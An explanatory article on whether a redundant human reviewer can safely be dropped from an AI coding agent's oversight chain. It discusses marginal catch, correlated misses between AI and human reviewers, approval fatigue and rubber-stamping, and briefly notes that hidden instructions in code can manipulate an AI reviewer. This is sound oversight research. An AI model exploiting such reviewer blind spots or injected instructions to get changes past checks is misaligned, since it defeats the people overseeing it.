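# Deciding when a redundant human checker can safely be removed from an AI oversight chain

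## What a redundant human checker is, and why its removal is now an issue

A redundant human checker is a person who checks an AI agent's work for faults that another checker, human or automated, also looks for. AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance, such as writing software or handling customer requests. They make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually put their work through more than one check before it takes effect. Some of these organisations are now removing the human checkers, often one at a time. Whether this is safe depends on which faults the people were catching and which the remaining checks would miss.

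### An example chain

Suppose a software company has a coding agent fix a bug in its payment system. The agent submits its fix as a pull request, which is a proposed edit to shared code. A separate AI model, the AI reviewer, reads the pull request and either passes it or sends it back. An engineer then reads the change and approves it. A second engineer reviews and signs off on the new version before it goes out to customers.

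The AI reviewer and the two engineers are checkers, meaning people or automated systems that can stop or correct an agent's action or output. Together they make up the oversight chain, which is all the checkers that an action or output passes before it takes effect or soon after. Someone who can only watch the agent is not a checker.

Suppose 100 of the agent's pull requests contain a flaw and the AI reviewer stops 70 of them. Its catch rate is 70% and its miss rate is 30%. The first engineer stops 18 of the remaining 30, and the second engineer stops 4 of the remaining 12. The last eight reach customers. Each is an escape, a flawed item that every checker in the chain misses. We can't calculate the second engineer's catch rate for all 100 flaws from these numbers, because that engineer never saw the 88 that the others had stopped.

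The second engineer is redundant in the engineering sense, meaning that another checker does the same task. The second sign-off is still useful, because without it the company in the example would have had twelve escapes instead of eight.

Two checkers can share a job title but do different tasks, so the overlap in their work needs to be checked. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools are widely used. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In a team like that, the AI reviewer may look for faulty lines while the human considers whether the change should be made at all. Reviewing also has uses besides catching flaws. One interviewee described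 it as the main way of keeping up with what was happening in the product. A person who is no longer needed to catch bugs may still be the only one who knows how the system fits together.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

Checkers also differ in when they can act. When an engineer approves each pull request, it can't be merged until that engineer agrees, which is often called having a human in the loop. A person who monitors the agent lets it work and steps in if something looks wrong (a human on the loop). A person who reviews afterwards sees the work once it has taken effect, and can repair the damage or change the system to prevent the same fault from recurring.

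*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws its main distinction between control, which acts before or during operation, and oversight, which either works at the level of policy or comes after the fact. In this account, oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "human oversight" more broadly, to mean any deliberate arrangement for one or more people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. It too separates a real-time layer, where someone can halt or override a single output, from a systemic layer, where developers watch for problems across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system.

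The three positions have different weaknesses. An approver can become a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human to tick a box, with no real room for judgement. Monitoring only works if the person understands what is happening and can react in time. Manheim and Homewood doubt that this is possible when language models change code in complex systems, since even the developers often don't know what a change will affect. Later review depends on someone recognising the failure, and by then the harm may already be done.

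Moving a person between these positions can easily be mistaken for keeping that person. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs a system called RADAR that lets low-risk code changes into its shared codebase without a human's prior approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes several routes through it. Some employee-written changes go in at once, and a colleague reads them later. Changes that pass a stricter test are never reviewed by a colleague. Bot-written changes that pass go in after a delay, during which a person may reject them. An organisation chart could show a human reviewer on the first and last of these routes, but neither route requires anyone to approve a change before it goes in.

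### Three different changes

"Taking the human out of the loop" can refer to three changes with quite different risks. In the example chain, the company might drop only the second engineer, which removes one of several checkers and leaves a human approval in place. It might instead replace the first engineer with another AI reviewer. The chain then has as many checkers as before, but two of them are AI models, which may share weaknesses. Or the company might do both, which removes the last human from the chain.

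Dismissing the second engineer is a modest step while the first is still there, but it removes the last human from the oversight chain if an AI model has already taken over the first engineer's job.

One policy can also combine two of the changes. For eligible bot-written code, RADAR replaces the human reviewer with a language model and a machine-learned risk score, which also removes the last required human approval. Meta later relaxed one of the score's thresholds so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from the safest 25%. When Adams and colleagues wrote, more than 331,000 changes had gone in through RADAR. Engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and production incidents (failures in the live service) occurred at one-fiftieth the rate.

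Those are good results for a system at that scale, but they don't measure what the human reviewers had been adding. RADAR selects low-risk changes, which would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever had reviewed them. Measuring the reviewers' contribution would require comparing similar low-risk changes with and without a human reviewer.

### Why organisations want shorter chains

The most obvious pressure is the growing volume of code to review. At Meta, the number of significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If the two figures apply to the same body of work, each developer now sends about three times as much code to review as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands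 of changes waiting.

Other companies show a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a vendor that tracks engineering teams' work. Among the more than 10,000 developers covered, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose 91%. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

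Each further human approval can add another queue, and finished work earns nothing while it waits. Reviewers must also be paid for their time. The median respondent to the same survey spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, or roughly 15% to 25% of a forty-hour week.

Newman and colleagues found no sign that AI reviewers lighten human reviewers' workload. If they did, a company could keep both. About 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, but those who used it, or who saw more of its comments, had no less difficulty keeping up. Users reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because the busiest people are the ones who turn to AI. Most respondents thought AI made their reviews better and faster. Still, if a human has to approve every change, the queue for that human remains, which helps to explain why some companies have gone from adding automated checkers to removing human ones.

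*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this argument to its conclusion. It argues that people cannot review more code just because agents write more, so a company that insists on human approval can move only as fast as its reviewers. It also argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, including finding defects and spreading knowledge of the code. Some firms already act on this view. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code. They also cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a free operating system, that require human review of every pull request. Laws on human review also apply in some settings.

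There is strong evidence of a bottleneck, but removing the human reviewer may not be the right fix. Part of the load comes from careless submissions. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify their own changes had become more common, and 26% said less common. Developers rated two remedies as especially helpful: better organisational support for reviewing and more checking by authors before they submit. Both shorten the queue without removing the reviewer.

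The quality of agents' work also matters, because the fewer flaws it contains, the fewer will get through any given oversight chain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that in popular repositories, agents' pull requests contained security warning signs no more often than people's did. One explanation it offers is that people may be giving agents small, well-specified tasks. If so, the result may not hold once companies give agents larger ones.

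Sometimes human review disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. Tired reviewers who approve without reading have much the same effect, even though the oversight chain still formally includes them.

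### What firms say they will allow

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies on whether they would let AI agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the answers changed sharply within a month. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said that their firm already let some changes into live systems on automated evaluation alone, or was building towards this within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

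The August wave had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at firms without autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. If the July group was similar in size, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop of 19 points. A larger share of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the figure fell among them too, from 88% to 61%.

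However, neither wave was a random sample. Both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer, and they were separate groups, so the surveys did not track the same firms from month to month. Plumb also reports that use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, and it seems at least as likely that the two waves reached different sorts of companies. If they did, that may also explain some of the fall from 75% to 56%.

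An earlier VentureBeat report, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), was based on 157 enterprises and put the share of firms allowing unreviewed changes or building towards them at 66%, apparently counting firms without agents. On that basis the August figure is 47%. The share already allowing such changes was 34% in the earlier report and 27% in August, while the share building towards them was 33% and then 20%. So if firms did become more cautious, they probably changed their plans more than their practice. They had some reason for caution, since 61% of August respondents whose firms test agents before release reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer. Plumb notes that the data do not establish why the answers changed.

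Two survey waves like these can show that enthusiasm for unreviewed changes was lower in one group of respondents than in another a month earlier, but they can't establish a trend across all companies. The surveys also covered only the removal of the last human before release, so they would have missed a firm that told VentureBeat it would keep human review but went from two reviewers to one.

Suppose the company in the example now wants to let its second engineer go. There are four questions that it has to answer:

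1. What does this engineer add? The company needs to know how many flaws the engineer stops that everyone else in the chain would miss.
2. Do the other checkers fail at the same moments? If the AI reviewer and the first engineer both rely on the agent's own summary of its change, one misleading summary could get past them both.
3. How much evidence is enough? A quiet month without the second engineer may mean that the engineer was unnecessary, or only that no serious flaw came along.
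4. What have earlier cuts already used up? If the company once had a tester and a third engineer in the chain, it should compare the added risk with that original chain, and not just with last month's.

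## What a second checker adds to the first

The second engineer in the payments example is worth keeping only for the flaws that nobody else stops. This engineer's marginal catch is the share of all flawed items that only this engineer stops. If the engineer leaves and everyone else works as before, exactly those items become escapes.

The second engineer's marginal catch is 4%, because that engineer caught four of the 100 flaws after the AI reviewer and the first engineer missed them. The company can read this number from its records because the second engineer checks last. The first engineer's marginal catch is harder to measure. That engineer caught 18 flaws, but the second might have caught some or all of them, so the marginal catch could be anything from zero to 18%.

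### Why a high catch rate can mislead

Suppose a company's existing checkers together stop 85 of 100 flaws, and the company is considering adding another. One candidate is a second AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the first. The other is a payments specialist who looks only for mistakes in refund and currency rules.

| Candidate | Stops, of the 85 flaws that others stop | Stops, of the 15 flaws that others miss | Catch rate | Marginal catch | Escapes left |
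|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI reviewer | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 15 |
| Payments specialist | 2 | 10 | 12% | 10% | 5 |

Adding the specialist, who catches only 12 flaws out of 100, cuts the number that get past the checkers by two-thirds. Adding the AI reviewer doesn't reduce that number, even though it catches far more flaws than the specialist, because the first checker already catches every flaw the AI reviewer finds.

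Marginal catch is the miss rate of the other checkers multiplied by the candidate's catch rate on the flaws they miss. For the specialist, that is 15% times 67%, or 10%. The candidate's overall catch rate is easier to measure, but it can replace the second number only if the checkers miss flaws independently of each other. Here, using it would credit the AI reviewer with 12% and the specialist with 1.8%, making the AI reviewer look like the better choice when the specialist is.

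The formula also implies that a reviewer can add no more than the others miss, so as AI reviewers improve, a human checking after them can add less. But a simple count treats all flaws alike. A reviewer who catches few additional flaws may still be worth having if those flaws are serious, such as a bug that charges customers twice.

### How an extra checker can make a chain worse

So far we have assumed that the other checkers behave the same whether or not the extra one is there. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which concerned guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add more guards. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure, and gave three ways this might happen.

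The first is common-mode error, a single fault that brings down every component at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) recounts Sagan's example of an aircraft with four engines, which is less likely than one with two to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the plane. Among guards, the equivalent is a recruit who secretly works for the attackers. An extra engineer who can edit or release code likewise gives an attacker one more account to steal, though an engineer who can only reject changes adds much less of this danger.

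Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, where people leave the work to each other. Suppose an engineer working alone catches 80% of flaws. Two such engineers who miss flaws independently would together catch 96% if they tried as hard as before. If each relaxes and catches only 60%, the pair catches 84%, so the gain from adding the second engineer falls from 16 percentage points to 4. If each catches less than about 55%, the pair does worse than one engineer working alone.

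The third is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because a backup exists. A developer who knows that two engineers will read a change may test it less. The reviewers might then catch the same share of flaws, but more flaws would reach customers because there were more to begin with.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that no public data existed on how strong they are, and that Sagan's result depended on the model chosen. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never collapses, and with a multiplier of 0.95 the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100%.

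A second guard helps even in Sagan's harsher version. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with one guard, 84% with two and 83% with three. Shirking removes about half of the gain the second guard should have added, but only adding the third lowers the overall chance of success. Bunn also describes benefits that Sagan's model leaves out. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run away.

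Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system in which managers respond to poor security by hiring more guards. Common-mode error made the policy backfire, and shirking made it inefficient and worsened the common-mode problem. Overcompensation did not make the policy backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a backfire. Ghaffarzadegan built Sagan's hypotheses into the equations, so the simulation shows only that these mechanisms could produce these results, not how often they do.

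### Complacency towards a machine

People can also leave the work to a machine. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully because it's usually right. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and was hard to train away. The experts became more vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied.

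Using a human engineer to back up an AI reviewer becomes harder as the reviewer improves, because fewer flaws reach the engineer, who then has less reason to expect one in the next change.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, makes a similar criticism of repeated human approval. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he said that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they eventually miss a real emergency, an example of normalisation of deviance, where harmless shortcuts become routine. The article gives no measurements of how quickly approvers at Amazon got worse, so this is an experienced engineer's judgement, though it fits the research on complacency.

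A reviewer may catch few errors that the other checkers miss, either because those checkers leave little to find or because the reviewer has stopped looking. In the second case, the reviewer might catch many more under better conditions.

### What happened when hospitals added a second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details separately. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug, so the second nurse can easily repeat the first one's mistake.

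In a randomised simulation trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair did both single checks and independent double-checks. The researchers planted errors among the medicines, which created 640 chances to detect one. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7%. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double-checks.

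If two nurses had each caught errors at the single-check rate and missed them independently, together they would have caught about 89%. So the second nurse added roughly half the gain expected from independent checks. Some errors were probably hard for both nurses to see, and some nurses tried less hard with a partner. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers.

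The benefit came entirely from the experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with a double-check. The early-career nurses' rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, which could be due to chance. Double-checking took about five extra minutes per set of medicines.

On real wards, the second check may barely resemble the one in the trial. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of the 3,563 (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. Among doses that required a double-check, errors did not differ significantly between those that got one and those that did not. Across the hospital, the checking nurses still spent about 133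 hours a day on double-checks.

For another 1,577 doses, the double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a second look helps most when someone has a reason to ask for it. But because nurses chose which doses to double-check, those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third did not measure the effect.

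The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients over 46 weeks. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference of about one error in every 1,160 doses. Some kinds of error were counted only if staff reported them, so the true rates were probably higher. In a second hospital trial, which covered 5,238 insulin injections, the apparent benefit of double-checking was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many injections. That trial also relied on self-reports for the double-checked injections and on medical records for the others, which probably made double-checking look more effective than it was.

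In the third trial, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the double-checking group caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking group. All of the double-checking group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking group. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin regardless of the checking policy.

Double-checking may be even harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

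None of this justifies abolishing second checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but defends using double-checks judiciously. Koyama and colleagues themselves note that a double-check may be most valuable for rare but catastrophic errors, which none of the studies could assess. They also list reasons a second nurse might add little, including that junior nurses may not correct senior ones.

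Nurses checking doses do a different job from engineers reading code, so the percentages won't carry over. But the Sydney study still shows how counting approvals can mislead a company. A hospital could have recorded a double-check for more than nine in ten required doses even though almost none of those checks were independent.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

If a second human adds so little in practice, agents could do the reviewing instead. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, made that case in June 2026 in *The End of Code Review*. He draws on earlier studies, with no new experiment, to argue that agents can serve every goal of code review, and that human review of agents' code neither assures quality nor keeps up with the volume.

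Monperrus takes the goals of review from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. The claim about style is easy to accept, since automated tools have enforced much of it for years. On defects, the paper cites a 2015 study at Microsoft that concluded that human reviews mostly fail to find deep bugs. It contrasts this with the progress of AI agents on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, where agents went from solving under 2% of the tasks to over 80%.

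Fixing a reported problem is a different task from noticing an unreported one in someone else's code. The paper also cites studies of AI reviewers, but the main ones date from 2022 and 2023 and probably understate what today's models can do. Even a recent comparison of catch rates would not settle the matter, because an AI reviewer could catch far more flaws than a human overall and still miss the ten in the table that only the payments specialist finds.

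Monperrus argues that agents miss fewer and fewer of the defects a human would catch, while the cost of human review stays the same, and that for routine changes the benefit of review has already dropped below its cost. The trend is plausible, because better AI reviewers leave fewer defects for a human to catch. But the paper doesn't measure how many such defects remain, so it can't show that the benefit is already below the cost.

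Whether an engineer's review is worth its cost depends partly on how much harm the flaws it stops would have done. Suppose each review takes $50 of an engineer's time, one change in 20 has a flaw, and the engineer's marginal catch is 4%. In 500 changes there are 25 flaws, and the company pays $25,000 for the engineer to stop one that would otherwise have escaped. That is too much if the typical escaped flaw is a misplaced button, but worth paying if it charges thousands of customers twice.

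The argument is weaker on passing on knowledge. An agent can write an explanation of every change, and it may well be clearer than a busy engineer's comment, but someone still has to read it. Monperrus accepts that informal conversations between colleagues could decline, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. Both also take engineers' time, which reduces the saving.

The second claim starts from the idea that human review used to be an independent check on human work. Monperrus argues that this breaks down when an agent writes the code, because its errors are too subtle to catch by reading a list of changes, and the reviewer approves whatever looks right and passes the tests. Reviewers certainly do this sometimes, but the 2015 Microsoft study cited for it came years before coding agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often people rubber-stamp agents' work.

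On the other hand, Ghanem argues that a human and an AI model are less likely to share blind spots than two AI models are, because they learn in such different ways. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and suggests using several different models and specialised security reviewers. It also acknowledges that an attacker can manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in code, an attack that doesn't work on people and has no complete defence.

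Volume is the strongest part of the case for ending human review, since hiring enough engineers to read everything agents write would cancel much of the benefit of using agents. But a shortage of reviewers is a reason to have them read selectively rather than not at all.

Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, novel design choices and code for which the law requires a named person to answer, and step in when an agent reports that it is uncertain. This makes the proposal more reasonable than its title suggests, but it depends heavily on sorting changes correctly. If an agent wrongly labels a change to the refund rules as routine, no human will see it, however good the company's specialist is. The sorting therefore needs testing as carefully as the AI reviewer does.

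### Repairing the reviewer's job

Critics of that proposal can agree that many human reviewers have become a formality and still want to keep them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build and deploy agents wears reviewers out. A person using an agent has to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People respond by approving without paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Experienced developers take other shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to do what its plan says.

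The damage may also outlast an afternoon's fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation gives operators less practice while leaving them the hardest cases. An engineer who rarely writes or debugs code may gradually lose the ability to find subtle mistakes in it, and a newcomer might never develop that ability. If so, a company that removes its reviewers could struggle to bring them back later, because nobody would still know the work well enough.

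Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to fix these conditions. A reviewer could record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, which makes it harder to simply agree with it. Employers could plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them, or have reviewers regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for the number of changes they approve.

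One of their proposals brings them closer to Monperrus than they first appear. They suggest limiting which actions need approval, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. A company that kept its human approver but cut approvals from 200 a day to 20 might get better decisions on those 20.

This reply is weakened by the fact that nobody has tested the proposed measures together. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI. Research on the subject is limited in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most of the literature is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments. Breaks, rotation and practice also use up reviewers' hours, which are already scarce.

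The argument still matters when a company is deciding whether to remove a reviewer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to change an outcome. If the second engineer has four minutes per release and sees only the agent's summary, a marginal catch of 4% is little evidence of what that engineer could do with an hour and the code itself.

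### What people do besides catching flaws

Ghanem asks what would be left for people if machines did all the checking they could. Different AI models can catch some of each other's mistakes, and conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can rule out certain faults without relying on a language model. Ghanem argues that people would keep three functions, and that none requires them to approve individual actions.

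Any checker, human or machine, compares the code with some requirement. If the requirement for refunds omits customers who paid in two currencies, the code can match it and still be wrong. Only the people the system is for can decide what it should do in that case.

A second checker also answers for the result. Ghanem's argument here rests on present rules, which assign responsibility to people and organisations, and Ghanem accepts that a country could choose differently. People who expect to justify a decision also tend to take more care over it.

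Finally, a second checker can halt the system from outside. An attacker who has corrupted the AI models may have compromised every check that depends on them. An independent automatic monitor can trigger the halt, but someone has to set its thresholds and decide whether to trust it.

A second engineer who knows the business well can spot a missing requirement, and those catches count towards the engineer's marginal catch if the company includes such flaws in its measurements. Deciding what the refund rule should be is normally somebody else's job. If the second engineer has ended up doing it unnoticed, the company should find that out before removing the engineer.

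A second signature adds less to accountability than it might seem, because each engineer can assume that the other checked the release properly. This is the shirking Sagan describes. Amazon's alternative to repeated approval, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", makes the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the particular action. The Next Web reports that Amazon's activity logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, so it is clear who must answer for an outage. This helps catch the flaw behind the outage only by making the employee more careful about deploying the agent.

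The second engineer can refuse to sign off on a release, but may have no authority to shut down the coding agent or reverse changes that are already live. A company that wants a human to be able to do these things has to give someone the access and authority separately, because the role of approver doesn't include them.

While the first engineer is still there, the company can usually assign all three functions to named people and then judge the second engineer mainly by the flaws that would be missed without them. If an AI model has already replaced the first engineer, the second may be the only person in the chain who would notice if the requirement itself was wrong.

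## How to measure whether two checkers fail independently

Suppose the payments company has two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, the second misses a tenth of what the first lets through, and 1% of flaws escape. But the share that escapes could be anywhere from zero, if each catches everything the other misses, to 10%, if both miss exactly the same flaws. Each reviewer's catch rate is 90% in all of these cases, so the company can't tell them apart by testing the reviewers one at a time.

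### Why two checkers tend to miss the same flaws

Some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all flaws. If they work separately, so that whether one catches a particular flaw doesn't affect whether the other does, they will both miss 0.25% of the easy flaws and about 30% of the hard ones, or 3.25% of all flaws. That is more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all flaws, even though neither reviewer influenced the other.

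Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule in the 1980s for separately written computer programs, and Ghanem applies it to AI models that write and check code. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that the first and second checkers miss flaw x. If the checkers work separately, both miss that flaw with probability a(x)b(x). The share of all flaws that both miss is the average of this product, E[ab].

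The covariance of a and b measures how far they are high on the same flaws. It is the average of (a − E[a])(b − E[b]), which multiplies out to E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. Rearranging gives:

Joint miss rate = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

In the example, the product of the miss rates is 1% and the covariance is 2.25%. The covariance is positive whenever both miss rates rise with the same underlying difficulty. It is zero if one of the checkers is equally likely to miss each flaw.

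Two AI models may make the same mistakes for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. Ghanem argues that overlapping training data gives them similar ideas of what normal code looks like, so a reviewing model tends to overlook the patterns that a writing model tends to produce. Organisational separation doesn't prevent this. IEEE 1012, a long-standing engineering standard, calls a verifier independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, but two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

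The covariance can also be negative, as Littlewood and Miller showed for programs that teams write using deliberately different methods. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 55% of flaws in the refund rules, which make up a tenth of all flaws, and 5% of everything else. An engineer misses 55% of timing flaws, which make up another tenth, and 5% of everything else. Each misses 10% overall, but only 0.75% of flaws get past both, compared with the 1% expected if they failed independently.

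### The coincident-miss ratio

The coincident-miss ratio is the rate at which two checkers miss the same flaw, divided by the product of their separate miss rates. It is 3.25 in the example with easy and hard flaws and 0.75 in the one with different methods.

The ratio also distinguishes the two candidates the company considered earlier, when its existing checkers missed 15 flaws in 100. The second AI reviewer missed 20, including all 15 of those. If it had failed independently of the existing checkers, they would have shared three misses, so the ratio is 5. The payments specialist missed 88 but shared only five misses with the existing checkers, compared with about 13 expected under independence, so its ratio is 0.38.

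Another way to get the same number is to divide the second checker's miss rate on flaws the first missed by its miss rate on all flaws. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that one detector of AI-written text missed 36% of the texts that another detector from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those the other had caught. Independence can also depend on the type of error. Detectors in the same study raised false alarms on human writing independently of each other, but their misses on AI writing were correlated.

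The ratio can't exceed one divided by the larger of the two miss rates. If both checkers miss 10% of flaws, the ceiling is 10, and if both miss half, it is 2. A ratio of 1.8 would therefore mean modest overlap in the first case and nearly total overlap in the second.

Many studies report a correlation instead, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that miss exactly the same flaws. If two checkers have the same miss rate m and the correlation is r, they both miss m² + r × m(1 − m) of the flaws. With a 10% miss rate, a correlation of 0.25 gives the 3.25% joint miss rate in the first example.

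Ghanem proposes a similar-looking ratio that compares a checker with the author of the work. It divides the checker's miss rate on the author's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the AI reviewer misses 30% of the coding agent's flaws but only 10% of flaws that engineers planted, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer probably shares some of the agent's blind spots. This helps the company choose an AI reviewer, but to decide whether it still needs the second engineer, the company has to know whether that engineer catches what the AI reviewer misses, which this ratio doesn't measure.

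### A scale from nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear plants often have to estimate dependence between people without having measured it. The THERP handbook (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983, gives them five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for calculating the second person's miss rate when the first person has already missed, based on the second person's usual miss rate, N. The table applies the formulas to two checkers who each have a usual miss rate of 10%.

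| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | With N = 10% | Escapes | Second checker's marginal catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 8.55% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0% |

The formulas are easier to remember as rates of copying. They work as if the second checker repeated the first one's miss one time in 20 (low), one time in seven (moderate) or half the time (high), and otherwise worked independently. When the two checkers have equal miss rates, these fractions are also the correlations between their misses (0.05, 0.14 and 0.5).

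Measured results can now be placed on the scale. In the nurses' simulation trial, pairs missed about twice as many errors as they would have if their failures were independent. The coincident-miss ratio is therefore about 2 and the correlation about 0.49, which is almost exactly high dependence, though some of that dependence may come from shirking.

Analysts choose a THERP level by expert judgement, so two of them could reasonably choose different levels for the same pair of checkers. The scale also has no level for checkers who fail together less often than independent checkers would, such as the AI reviewer and the engineer with different methods. A company should measure how often its own checkers fail together if it can.

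### Planting faults in front of both checkers

A working oversight chain doesn't produce the data needed to measure independence, because the second checker never sees what the first one stopped. The company can collect this data by using seeded faults, which are known flaws planted on purpose. It puts them in ordinary-looking changes, sends every change to both checkers separately, and removes the flaws before release.

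Suppose it plants 200. The AI reviewer misses 30, the engineer misses 40, and both miss the same 18. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 30 × 40 / 200, or six, so the ratio of actual to expected shared misses is 3.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the planted flaws. If engineers invent them all, the AI reviewer may do better on them than on the coding agent's real mistakes. If the flaws are all about equally difficult, the covariance shrinks and the reviewers will look more independent than they are. The reviewers must also not know which changes contain planted flaws, since people look harder when they know they are being tested. Because shared misses are rare, the company needs more planted flaws to estimate the ratio than to estimate a catch rate.

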